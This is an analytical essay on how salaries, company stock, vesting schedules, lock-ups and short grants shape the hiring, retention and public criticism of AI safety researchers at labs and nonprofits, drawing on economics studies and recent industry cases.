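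The range of ability among possible applicants could also have mattered. In Mexico and Zambia, better terms attracted people with higher test scores. In Uganda, the groups had similar education and income, so no gain in ability offset the loss of committed applicants. Deserranno suggests that the villagers may have differed too little in ability for higher pay to attract stronger candidates.

Careful hiring can screen out people who only want the money. It helped in Zambia but was not enough in Uganda. BRAC's guidelines there favoured candidates who cared about the community, and its staff tended to choose them. They still hired less committed promoters in the high-pay villages because the advertised pay had discouraged many of the most committed women from applying.

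Another experiment, with agricultural advisers in Sierra Leone, had less encouraging results for recruitment. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, reports "no good news" from changing how the advisers were recruited. But financial incentives improved the service and did little to crowd out other motives.

For AI safety, the Ugandan result is most relevant to new organisations whose purpose is unclear to outsiders. If a start-up describes its work as "AI research for a safer future" and offers a very high salary, a researcher worried about AI could suspect that it is another AI company. METR faces less of this risk because most potential applicants already know what it does.

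### The argument over nonprofit salaries

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether nonprofits should pay close to what labs pay. Supporters of high pay argue that many capable engineers would like to work on safety, but not for a third of their present income. The Mexican experiment partly supports them, since higher pay attracted stronger applicants and led more people to accept offers.

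Opponents reply that the money could pay for more people. Suppose a nonprofit has $12 million a year and each researcher costs it $400,000, half of which is salary. It can employ 30 people. If it doubles salaries and other costs stay the same, it can employ only 20, who must be 1.5 times as productive on average to get as much done. Supporters think this is easy to achieve in research, where one good idea can be worth more than years of competent work. Whether the higher salaries are worthwhile depends on how well the nonprofit can recognise people who have such ideas, which may be difficult when applicants are new to safety.

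Raising salaries to attract researchers is also more expensive than it looks, because existing staff will expect the same pay. *Strengthening State Capabilities*, a study in Mexico, reports in its abstract an elasticity of labour supply of around 2, meaning that a 1% higher wage increased the number of willing workers by about 2%. If the same were true of safety researchers, a nonprofit with 20 people on $200,000 could attract ten more by paying $250,000. Its salary bill would rise from $4 million to $7.5 million, or $350,000 for each extra researcher. The Mexican figure probably won't apply exactly to AI researchers, but the existing staff would cost more in either case. Supporters of higher pay can answer that the raises for existing staff aren't wasted if they persuade some of them to stay.

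Retention is a stronger argument for modest raises than for matching the labs' pay, because a nonprofit can keep some researchers without closing the whole gap. If a lab pays $700,000 more and a raise reduces the difference to $600,000, the nonprofit keeps every researcher who would leave for the larger difference but not the smaller one. Opponents doubt that there are many such researchers, and no study has counted them.

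Low pay also favours people who have savings, no children and no debts. Supporters of higher pay consider this unfair, and it means nonprofits lose committed researchers who can't afford the job. Opponents can accept this and still object to lab-level salaries, since a researcher with two children in San Francisco may need $200,000 but fairness doesn't require paying them $500,000.

The most heated disagreement is about motive. Opponents of higher pay worry that people who come for the money will leave for more money, perhaps to do capabilities research, and will care less about reducing risk while they stay. Sauermann and Cohen give this some support. In their data on more than 11,000 scientists and engineers in industry, a desire for intellectual challenge seemed to benefit innovation more than a desire for pay did. But their study compared people with different motives and did not test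 what happens when an employer raises salaries.

The best reply comes from the Zambian study. A researcher who could earn $1 million at a lab gives up $600,000 by joining a nonprofit that pays $400,000, so greed is a poor explanation for the choice. The concern is that high pay will also attract people who could not get a lab job and for whom $400,000 is the best offer, whether or not they care about safety. A nonprofit that raises salaries therefore needs to select strictly for ability as well as commitment, and one that can't judge ability well has good reason to be cautious about raising pay.

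Opponents also fear that a large payroll makes an organisation dependent on a few rich donors, or tempts its leaders to look for commercial revenue. In the example above, $12 million would support 20 people for 18 months at the lower salary and for 12 months at the higher one. Supporters can point out that the risk comes from total spending, so a nonprofit could hire fewer people at higher salaries and have the same runway. But losing one or two researchers to a lab would hurt a smaller team more.

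### Choosing between very high incomes

The Mexican government varied pay by about $125 a month, so the results are almost no help in estimating how many researchers would give up $600,000 a year. The economic reasoning applies to researchers better than the numbers do, although an extra dollar usually matters less to people who already have a lot of money.

Economists often assume that people care about proportional changes in income. Suppose a researcher would accept a cut of at most a sixth, from $300,000 to $250,000, to do safety work. If a lab offered them $750,000, they would give up the same share, now $125,000, and work for a nonprofit at $625,000. But if the nonprofit still paid $250,000, they would have to take a cut of two-thirds, and they would refuse. High incomes make people willing to sacrifice more dollars, but lab pay has risen so far that this may not be enough.

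The proportional rule may fail for people who feel they have enough money. A researcher with several million dollars in stock they can sell might hardly notice another $500,000, and could choose between jobs almost entirely by the work. Someone with the same salary but no savings might choose quite differently, so wealth could predict these choices better than income.

Pay can also influence researchers who don't want more money for themselves. A researcher who would be happy with $400,000 at a nonprofit could earn $1 million at a lab and, ignoring tax, give away the other $600,000. If an employee costs a nonprofit twice their salary, that gift would fund a safety researcher earning $300,000. The researcher should still prefer the nonprofit if they would do much better work there than the person they could fund, or if they think their work at the lab would do harm. Otherwise, a larger pay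 gap gives even a selfless researcher more reason to join the lab, provided they do give the money away.

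## How company stock affects who stays, who leaves and who speaks

Most of the pay gap between frontier labs and nonprofits comes from stock. A researcher who resigns keeps the salary they have earned but may lose stock the company promised them years earlier. Stock therefore affects when people leave as well as which job they take, and it gives them a financial reason to care about their employer's reputation. Economists have measured how stock affects leaving fairly well among other kinds of workers, but there is far less evidence on whether it changes what people say.

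### What a researcher forfeits by leaving

Suppose a lab grants a new researcher $2.4 million of stock over four years, or $600,000 a year. A salary of about $400,000 brings total pay to about $1 million a year, which matches Epoch AI's rough estimate for a mid-level OpenAI researcher. The grant has a one-year cliff, so the first $600,000 vests all at once after twelve months, and $50,000 vests each month after that.

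| Month of leaving | Stock kept | Stock forfeited | Kept if the share price has risen fivefold | Forfeited if the share price has risen fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0 | $2.4 million | $0 | $12 million |
| 12 | $600,000 | $1.8 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| 24 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| 47 | $2.35 million | $50,000 | $11.75 million | $250,000 |

The forfeited amounts overstate the loss, because the researcher would have had to keep working to receive the stock and can earn money elsewhere in that time. The stock they would receive by staying a little longer is a better measure of the pressure on them. At month 4, eight more months of work bring $600,000, or $75,000 a month. At month 11, one more month brings the full $600,000, so even a researcher with serious doubts about the company would probably wait. From month 12, each additional month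 brings only $50,000.

A fivefold rise in the share price multiplies all these sums by five. Companies usually set new grants in dollars at the current share price, so a colleague who joins after the rise may get $600,000 of stock a year while the researcher collects $3 million a year for similar work. An ordinary offer from another employer won't match that. But after two years the researcher also owns $6 million of vested stock, and if they can sell it, they may feel able to take a job that pays very little. People will differ in whether the stock they would give up or the wealth they already have matters more to them.

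Few valued employees reach month 47 with only $50,000 left to vest, because companies often award further grants before the first one has fully vested.

Unvested stock is a bigger obstacle to leaving a lab for independent safety work at a nonprofit than to joining another lab. A rival lab that badly wants a researcher can replace the stock they forfeit with its own, but a nonprofit has no stock to offer.

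### Vested stock and the right to sell it

Employees who resign lose their unvested stock but normally keep what has vested, though they may have no way to sell it. Staff at a private company usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets them sell shares to investors. After the company lists its stock, they have to wait for the lock-up to end. Once they can sell freely, they can turn the shares into savings without needing anything more from the company.

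A lock-up can lead employees to delay resigning, even though it wouldn't last any longer if they left. Someone with $1.2 million in locked-up shares and $20,000 in the bank can't live on the shares, so they may stay in a salaried job until they can sell some.

Tender offers give a private company more power over former employees, because the company decides who can take part. A former employee who criticises the company in public might worry about losing the only chance to sell. A listed company has no such power after the lock-up, since shareholders can sell through a stockbroker.

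### How vesting changes the timing of departures

The most relevant study of ordinary employees, *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018), looked at companies that gave stock options to much of their workforce. An option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, so it is worth exercising only if the share price rises above that level. The options typically vested in three years, and during that time annual departures fell by about 2% of the company's workforce.

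In a company with 1,000 employees, the options would mean 20 fewer departures a year, or 60 over three years. But in the fourth year about 52 extra people would leave, reversing 87% of the reduction. Aldatmaz and colleagues conclude that the options delayed departures without permanently reducing them.

The options probably caused the delay. Departures fell only when the stock market had done well since the grant, which is when unvested options are valuable and resigning is expensive. Companies that grant options may also keep staff by treating them well in other ways, but that alone would not produce this pattern. A 2014 draft of the study, *The Option To Quit*, also found a larger effect at market leaders, such as companies with unusually high valuations or profit margins. Frontier labs have very high valuations, so the effect could be large there too.

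In *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026) used records of individual employees and found that the quitting rate of option owners rose by 88% to 239% shortly after vesting dates. The employees had delayed leaving by three to five months. The increase appeared only among people who left voluntarily, as expected if they were waiting for their options to vest.

The effect was much larger among chief executives. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) studied 723 American companies that let their executives' options vest early. A new accounting rule was about to make companies count the cost of unvested options against their profits, and immediate vesting avoided the charge. The change brought vesting forward by 19 months on average and let a departing chief executive keep an extra $0.8 million of options, about a year's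 worth of equity pay.

Some companies might have sped up vesting for executives who were already planning to leave. To rule this out, the study compared companies with different deadlines for avoiding the charge. Each deadline depended on when the company's financial year ended, which the company had fixed long before. Companies with an early deadline mostly sped up vesting in 2005, and the others in 2006. Resignations rose first in the early group and a year later in the late one. When companies accelerated one standard deviation more of the options, the share of chief executives who left voluntarily rose from 5% to 21.2%, and turnover among a wider group of top executives rose from 8.8% to 21.3%.

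None of these studies is about AI researchers. Ordinary staff with small option grants probably have less at stake than a frontier lab researcher who gets 60% of their pay in stock. In that respect the researcher is more like a chief executive, though chief executives are usually older and may be leaving to retire. Vesting dates very likely influence when lab researchers leave. The studies give less reason to think stock keeps many of them at a lab permanently, unless the lab keeps giving them new grants.

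Even a five-month delay can matter in a fast-moving field. A safety researcher who waits that long to join a nonprofit might miss the period when their skills would have been most useful there, and a capabilities researcher who waits spends those months making models more capable.

### What happens after a company lists

A stock listing often makes employees rich and can change what their company wants from them. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) measured the effect on inventors by comparing companies that listed with companies that filed to list but then withdrew. Both groups had wanted to list, so they were at a similar stage. Companies often withdrew when the technology-heavy NASDAQ index fell in the two months after they filed, so whether they listed depended partly on luck. Bernstein used those market movements to separate the effect of listing from other differences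 between the companies.

Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave companies that went public, according to Andrews (2013), who described an earlier version of the study for Stanford's business school. This means that if 20 in 100 would otherwise have left, about 24 would leave after the company went public. The companies produced as many patents as before, but the patents were about 40% less novel, judging by how often later patents cited them. The companies were also more likely to generate spin-offs, which suggests that some of the departing inventors started businesses.

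Employees may leave because of their new wealth, or because managers become more cautious when they have to satisfy outside shareholders. Andrews reports that more inventors left, and innovation fell further, at companies whose chief executive did not also chair the board and so had less protection from market pressure. This might matter less at Anthropic. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. Outside investors have limited power to make the company more cautious about research, but they can sell their shares, which would reduce the value of employees' stock.

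Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2020), in *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation*, applied the same method to US Census records covering all kinds of staff. They found that listing raised the rate at which employees left for key positions at young companies by more than five percentage points. The increase was greatest in high-tech industries and among younger and better-paid staff, and most AI researchers fit that description. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because five points is surprisingly large when, on average, only 2.3% of employees at companies that filed to list made such a move within three years.

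An earlier version of the research, *Going Entrepreneurial?*, found no change in departures to established companies. It suggested that employees with stock grants had become wealthy enough to risk joining a start-up. The 2020 version puts more weight on another explanation, that listed companies experiment less and creative people go elsewhere.

If researchers leave after a listing mainly because they have become wealthy, a listing could also help them move to nonprofits, where pay is low and funding uncertain. Studies of other windfalls test this more directly. If researchers leave mainly because a cautious employer frustrates them, they may prefer to start another AI company. Neither study counted moves to nonprofits. *IPOs and Innovation* (Bernstein 2012) points out that departures can benefit society because inventors can pursue their next venture, but someone worried about AI risk might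 not welcome a new capabilities company.

### OpenAI drops its cliff

In December 2025 OpenAI stopped making new employees wait for their first stock to vest. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, describes the previous wait as one year, but HR Grapevine's *OpenAI scraps six-month equity cliff for new hires* says the company had already cut it from twelve months to six that April. Six months is more likely, because the second account is more detailed and might explain where the one-year figure came from.

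OpenAI wanted new staff to take risks without worrying that it might dismiss them before they received any stock, according to HR Grapevine. Walker, who studies start-up pay at the equity-management company Carta, emphasises competition for researchers. He argues that OpenAI risks more by missing out on a talented person than by having someone leave after six months with a lot of money.

Without a cliff, the researcher in the table could leave after four months with $200,000 of stock, if the grant vested monthly from the start. Researchers would then forfeit less stock if they tried a lab and left because its approach to safety was worse than expected. But removing the cliff also removes a reason to hesitate before joining, so more people who are unsure about lab work might join, even if they can also leave sooner. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shortened its vesting period in 2025, and people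 involved in its hiring told reporters that more candidates then accepted offers. Their impression is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the change in vesting.

HR Grapevine cites financial documents in which OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based pay in 2025, nearly half its projected revenue. Employees who leave early with stock add to this expense. OpenAI's willingness to accept the added cost suggests that it worried more about hiring than about losing people in their first few months.

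### Why people left Thinking Machines

In January 2026, senior researchers Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and returned to OpenAI. Reports soon followed that two more researchers were leaving. The company had launched in February 2025, so its first employees may have left because they had just passed a one-year vesting cliff, but the timing alone doesn't show this.

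The dates fit only loosely. The January departures came slightly less than a year after the launch, though some staff may have started earlier. Andrew Tulloch, another cofounder, had left for Meta in late 2025. Founders' stock may also vest on different terms from other employees'. Murati told staff that the company had dismissed Zoph, while OpenAI said he had already told her he was thinking of leaving.

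Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, give other reasons for the departures. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the start-up's staff told them that the departures had more to do with money than anything else, and that OpenAI was offering some people "insane packages" to return. Established labs also had more computing power and clearer product plans. Stock in a young company looked riskier, while Google and Meta offered researchers large, fast-vesting grants that they could sometimes turn into cash within months. These reasons can explain the departures without any effect from vesting, though they don't rule one out.

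The departures may also have encouraged one another. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) models a company whose prospects worsen whenever a hard-to-replace employee leaves, which gives the others a reason to leave too. Vesting stock and shared bonus pools can slow this down because they pay the remaining staff more when colleagues go. If ten researchers share a $10 million bonus pool equally, each expects $1 million. If two leave, the other eight can expect $1.25 million each. But if the departures hurt the company enough to shrink the pool below $8 million, those who stay get less than $1 million each.

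The model is theoretical and was not built around AI companies, but it suggests why a rival might pay far more for a small group of founders than their own work would justify, and why a researcher's decision to leave can depend on guesses about what colleagues will do. Similarly, if the best-known members of a lab's safety team resign over safety, the rest may expect the team to lose influence and decide their own work there is no longer worthwhile.

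### Anthropic's lock-up

Most of the wealth of Anthropic's employees was still on paper after the company's listing in November 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so charities hoping for donations of stock must also wait.

Staff and other insiders, excluding the founders, could sell up to about 315 million shares on the first day. If that was the full 10% of their locked-up holdings that they were allowed to sell, those holdings came to about 3.15 billion shares, worth around $280 billion at the price two days after the listing. That figure is only a rough guide to what they could take away, since it probably includes unvested awards and doesn't subtract the cost of exercising options. It is also a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, because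 early staff and senior managers may hold most of the stock.

Later releases are gradual, with four between mid-December and early February covering about 1.3 billion shares, according to MarketWatch. Including the first-day shares, the total by then is about 1.6 billion, or roughly a tenth of the 15.5 billion shares under lock-up agreements across all types of shareholder. Another 1.7 billion become available shortly after Anthropic reports its results for 2026.

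Employees bear the risk of a falling price in the meantime. The shares fell 21% from their first trade to the close two days later, although they were still 6% above the $83 that investors paid in the offering. A researcher whose locked-up stock was worth $6 million at the first trade would have had about $4.75 million at that close. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes how shares in the chipmaker Cerebras also fell sharply in the six months after it listed, hurting employees who had kept theirs.

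The researcher would have lost the same amount after resigning, so the lock-up itself is a weak reason to stay at Anthropic. Unvested stock is a stronger reason. Still, some researchers may want cash before moving to a job with low pay or uncertain funding, and their resignations could cluster in spring 2027. They might have wanted to leave for a year and been waiting until they could afford it, so a wave of departures then would not show that people had suddenly become more worried about AI risk.

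### Jacob Coxon leaves before his stock vests

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention in September 2026, left before any of his company stock vested. He told Axios that he had worked there for four months and that employees' first stock vested after six (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

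If Coxon's grant was the size of the one in the table, waiting two more months would have brought him $300,000, though his actual grant may have been larger or smaller. He still had stock in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have made the loss easier to bear but also gave him a financial interest in the industry he was criticising. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but that he feared pressure to race would force companies to cut corners.

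Coxon's case shows that someone can walk away from a valuable grant just before it vests. It doesn't show how often this happens, because reporters cover researchers who quit publicly, not those who decide to wait two months for their stock to vest. Coxon was also unusual in that he had spent little time at Anthropic and had stock from elsewhere. A colleague with the same fears, three years of unvested grants and no other savings would have faced a harder choice.

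To find out what is typical, one would need to know how many researchers with worries about AI risk were approaching a vesting date and how many of them left before it. Company records could show whether resignations jump just after vesting dates, as they did in the study by Gong and colleagues, but not who was worried, so someone would also have to ask the researchers.

### OpenAI's old exit agreements

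Coxon gave up stock by leaving. Until 2024, OpenAI employees could lose stock they already owned by refusing to promise silence after they left.

OpenAI then gave employees much of their pay as profit participation units, which were rights to a share of future profits. New employees signed paperwork that required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including vested ones. In a general release, two sides usually agree not to sue each other. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's release also contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that departing staff were not allowed to reveal this promise. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers, which were the only way to sell the units.

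A researcher with $1.2 million in vested units could therefore sign, stay quiet and keep them, or refuse to sign and risk losing them all. Under ordinary vesting, employees who leave give up their unvested equity but don't lose more by speaking afterwards. The OpenAI agreement put vested equity at risk too, and long-serving staff, who probably knew most about the company, had the most to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there and left because he had lost trust in its leaders, refused to sign even though he expected to lose his equity.

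Soon after Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then told former employees it would not cancel their vested units and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company. It also dropped that promise from its standard exit paperwork, and the following month it said current and former staff could take part in tender offers on equal terms.

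Even if OpenAI never cancelled any units, as Altman said, the clause could have kept people quiet, because employees had no way to know that the company wouldn't use it. Nobody can measure how much criticism it prevented. The silence of former OpenAI employees before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had no concerns. Silence since then is somewhat more informative because the agreements have ended, but people may still stay quiet to protect friendships, future jobs or the value of their stock.

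### Does stock bias judgement about risk?

Critics of the labs argue that people with millions of dollars in company stock have a strong motive to believe that the company's work is safe. Defenders reply that many such people publicly warn about the dangers.

Stock can change what people do. In *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, Ladika and Sautner (2019) studied an accounting change that led companies to speed up vesting. Once chief executives could cash in sooner, they cut investment, reported higher short-term earnings and later sold more of their equity. A lab manager deciding whether to delay a product for another safety test might face a similar temptation just before a lock-up ends. The study shows that financial incentives affect decisions, but it leaves open whether they affect honest beliefs, because the chief executives may have known they were sacrificing the future. Most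 researchers also have much less control over their company's results than chief executives do.

Lab staff and outsiders could also hold different beliefs because of who joins the labs. *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* compared several explanations for company-wide option plans, using data on grants to middle managers. It rejected the idea that companies use them to make people work harder. The data fitted two other explanations, that options help retain employees and that they attract people who value them more than others do, which is called sorting. People who expect an AI company to succeed will value its stock more, and they may also be more optimistic about AI in general. Lab staff could then be less worried than outsiders even if owning stock changed no one's mind.

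Some current employees do speak out. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Employees can also put pressure on managers from inside. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes one such dispute at OpenAI, using internal Slack messages. Stock therefore doesn't silence everyone who holds it, but a milder bias could still be common, since the colleagues who stayed silent don't appear in the news.

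Not every warning hurts the share price. Calling a technology dangerous implies that it is powerful, which may attract investors. An employee who says that AI could be dangerous may therefore be risking little. Coxon insisted in his resignation post that the builders' fears were "not a marketing stunt", evidently because he expected readers to suspect one. Hubinger's statement that his own company had no plan is harder to explain as salesmanship, and so is a call to stop training larger models.

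Most employees would lose little money if their criticism lowered the company's share price. Suppose a researcher owns $6 million of stock in a company worth $1.5 trillion, and their public criticism lowers the share price by 1%. They lose $60,000, while all the shareholders together lose $15 billion. The company therefore has much more reason to discourage the criticism than the researcher has to avoid it. A researcher who keeps quiet for financial reasons is more likely to fear losing their job and unvested stock than lowering the share price.

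The effect of company stock on private beliefs is harder to settle. The best test would ask the same researchers, before and after they sold their shares, how dangerous they thought their company's work was. Such a study is possible at Anthropic, where staff will be able to sell in stages through 2027. If sellers' estimates of the danger rose and those of similar colleagues who kept their shares did not, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.

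## How short and uncertain grants affect careers

Staff at a frontier lab lose stock if they leave too early, whereas researchers who live on grants see their money run out on a fixed date whether or not they want to leave. The best evidence on how funding gaps affect careers comes from US health research, where gaps of a few months pushed some junior researchers out of science. These gaps had almost no effect in labs that had a second large grant.

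### From application to renewal

Suppose a researcher in the United States asks a charitable fund for $60,000 to spend a year on independent safety work. The request is fairly ordinary. EA Funds reports in *Transformative AI Fund* that its new fund for work on AI typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. It also reports that its older Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, or about $43,000 per grant.

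While researchers wait for a decision, those with jobs can keep them, but those whose last grant has ended have to live on savings. EA Funds admits that applicants who don't get money in time may settle for a PhD or a secure job in which they do less good. It wants the new fund to reply quickly but hasn't yet promised a response time, and it expects replies to be slower in the first few months.

If the application succeeds, the researcher can't spend the whole $60,000. Tax treatment varies by country and type of grant. In the US, if the grant counts as self-employment income, the researcher pays both the worker's and the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, about $8,500 in total. If health insurance costs another $6,000, that leaves $45,500 before income tax, or about $3,800 a month for 12 months. The researcher also has no paid leave or employer pension contributions.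 If the next grant starts three months late, the same money has to last 15 months, at about $3,000 a month.

Researchers on short grants have to start looking for the next one well before the current one ends. If a fund takes three months to decide, someone on a one-year grant has to apply by the ninth month to avoid a gap. Someone on a six-month grant has to apply after three months, when they may have little to show. Applications also take up research time. A researcher who spends a month on each round, including approaches to backup funders, loses a sixth of a six-month grant but only a thirty-sixth of a three-year one.

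### The odds of repeated renewal

Let p be the chance that a renewal succeeds. If it is the same every time and one decision doesn't affect the next, the chance of getting through n renewals in a row is

pⁿ

A researcher on one-year grants needs five renewals to have funding in the sixth year. On three-year grants, they need only one.

| Still funded in | Renewals needed with one-year grants | Chance if p = 0.6 | Chance if p = 0.8 | Renewals needed with three-year grants | Chance if p = 0.6 | Chance if p = 0.8 |
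|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 1 | 60% | 80% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Year 4 | 3 | 22% | 51% | 1 | 60% | 80% |
| Year 6 | 5 | 8% | 33% | 1 | 60% | 80% |
| Year 9 | 8 | 2% | 17% | 2 | 36% | 64% |

If a fund makes one-year grants and turns down only one renewal in five, two-thirds of its researchers would lose their funding before the sixth year.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of three-year grants, because a funder would probably be stricter about committing three more years of money. But the funder would have to be much stricter to cancel the advantage. Researchers would be as likely to reach the fourth year with a fund that approved 51% of three-year renewals as with one that approved 80% of one-year renewals.

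The formula also treats all researchers as equally likely to succeed. If half of a group had a 90% chance at every renewal and the other half had a 30% chance, 60% would get through the first renewal and about 30% would still have funding in the sixth year. Nearly all of those still funded would come from the stronger half, which is what a funder would want. If everyone's chance were 60%, only 8% would still have funding in the sixth year.

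Being able to apply to a second funder also helps. If two funders each approve 60% of renewals and decide independently, there is an 84% chance that at least one approves, and the chance of still having funding in the sixth year rises from 8% to 42%. The benefit is much smaller if both funders depend on the same donor or ask the same people for advice. No AI safety fund seems to publish its renewal rates, so the 60% and 80% figures are only illustrations.

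### Late grants in US health research

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied people whose labs depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States. Its standard grant, the R01, usually lasts four or five years. Lab heads start applying for renewal about a year before it ends, but a late federal budget or a demand for revisions can delay the money. The study covers only grants that the NIH eventually renewed. Between 2005 and 2018, about a fifth of them had a funding gap of more than 30 days, and the median gap was 88 days.

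Tham and colleagues used university payment records to find out who worked in each lab, then followed those people through tax and census data. The most important group was 4,200 people in 600 labs with only one R01. They compared how careers changed after the grant's end date in labs that had a funding gap and in labs that didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two sets of labs, provided careers in both sets would have followed similar paths without the gap.

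In labs without a funding gap, the share of people with no US earnings rose from 4.2% the year before the grant expired to 12.3% five years after, through normal turnover. A gap added three percentage points overall and six among graduate students and postdocs. Professors, who often have long-term contracts with their universities, were no more likely to stop working after a gap.

About half of the additional people without US earnings were missing from the 2020 census, which suggests they had left the country. Among graduate students and postdocs, the share was 70%. Few of those who stopped earning in the US because of a gap seem to have continued research abroad, since 87% of the increase was among people who were also not publishing.

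After a gap in their lab's funding, people who stayed employed in the US earned about 20% less than people in labs without one. They were no more likely to move to a company, but they were more likely to start a new university job. Tham and colleagues interpret this as a sign of less stable academic careers.

The gaps had no measurable effect on employment, and little effect on pay, in 1,200 labs with more than one R01, where lab heads could move salaries to another grant. This difference makes it more likely that the gaps themselves caused the losses in single-grant labs, since most other explanations would apply to both kinds of lab. Poor research is also an unlikely explanation, because the interrupted single-grant labs had published slightly more than the others beforehand, and the results hardly changed when Tham and colleagues adjusted for how often each lab had resubmitted its application.

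Long gaps did no more damage than short ones. Tham and colleagues suggest this is because universities struggle to cover even a short gap, and their interviews with six lab heads support this. One said a technician had already started another job by the time the money came. Another had to warn staff six months in advance if funding was not secure, so people could begin leaving before any gap. A third said that a lab head with only one R01 grant is "really exposed."

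An AI safety researcher on a personal grant is much more like a postdoc in a single-grant lab than a professor, with no long contract and often no second source of pay. Their risk of leaving research could be even higher than the study found, because it left out everyone whose grant the NIH refused to renew.

The drop in earnings is less likely to carry over to safety researchers. A biology postdoc who loses funding may have to take a worse academic job, but a safety researcher who can train large models might get a company job that pays several times as much. A funding gap could therefore lead them to join a lab safety team or move into capabilities research. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

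### When public funding is cut

A late grant is a milder setback than a cancelled or smaller programme. The NIH issued 12,588 grants in 2025, down from an average of 16,099 a year between 2015 and 2024, according to *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), a report from the technology policy think tank ITIF.

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) examines what university researchers do when public funding shrinks. It covers 61 narrow federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. The recovery suggests that budget politics caused the cuts, not a loss of promise in the field. The study compares 1,300 researchers who had relied mainly on those programmes with 16,700 whose programmes had no such cut.

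Federal funding for the affected researchers fell by 28%, but their total funding fell by only 14% because they replaced some of the loss. In fields where private funding was common, it rose by 29%. That figure is imprecise, but there is stronger evidence that private sources supplied a larger share of the researchers' funding. Federal funding fell by about 39% for researchers whose federal grants were at least two years old, compared with 20% for those with more recent grants, because researchers with older grants were more likely to need new money that year.

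The cuts made researchers about 30% less likely to work at a university. Affected researchers also published about 15% fewer papers and were roughly twice as likely to be an inventor on a patent in a given year. Babina and colleagues think private funding explains much of this, because companies that sponsor research often demand rights to the results, while federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish or use them.

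A university safety researcher who loses a public grant might likewise turn to a frontier lab for money and then have less freedom to publish. But the study's "private" category includes nonprofits as well as companies. Charities already pay for most academic AI safety groups, so the researcher might well go first to a donor, who is less likely to want the work kept secret.

Lasting cuts can also send researchers into companies. US military funding for university research fell by nearly two-thirds between 1970 and the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. *Retreating from Science*, a study of those cuts, found that early-career scientists who had military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, many of them for industry. The military had been an especially important funder of the physical sciences and engineering, where companies could probably use the same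 skills. Companies can also use AI researchers' skills, so the 1970s may be a better guide than the late health grants to where AI researchers would go if they lost funding.

### Secure funding and riskier research

Short grants can also discourage projects that might fail, even among researchers who do get their grants renewed. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi proposed three projects to the NIH. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put most of his effort into it anyway, knowing that his funding would probably end if he had no strong results in time. The method worked, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for it.

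Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) open *Incentives and Creativity* with Capecchi's story and ask whether safer funding leads more scientists to take such risks. In a 2011 revision, they compared NIH grants with appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity. The institute appointed scientists for about five years and usually renewed them at least once. It funded the person and let them change direction, whereas an NIH grant paid for a defined project, typically for three to five years. Scientists whom the institute dropped still got two years of reduced funding while they looked for other money.

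The first review ended 15.5% of appointments, and the second ended 28.3% of those that remained, so about 61% of the scientists would pass both. A researcher on one-year grants with an 80% chance of renewal each time has roughly the same chance of reaching a third year.

The difficulty in comparing the two groups is that the institute chose scientists who were already outstanding. They might have produced more important work under any funding. Azoulay and colleagues tried to deal with this selection effect in three steps:

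1. They compared 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, most of whom still needed NIH grants.
2. They estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from earlier high-impact papers, NIH funding, career age and other characteristics. They dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group, and gave more weight to prize winners who looked like the institute's choices.
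3. They compared the change in each scientist's output after the appointment, which removes the effect of permanent differences in talent or personality.

By this method, the appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1%. The institute's scientists also published 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for publication year. Scientists who take bigger risks would be expected to have more successes and more failures. If the institute had only picked better scientists, there would be less reason to expect the increase in failures.

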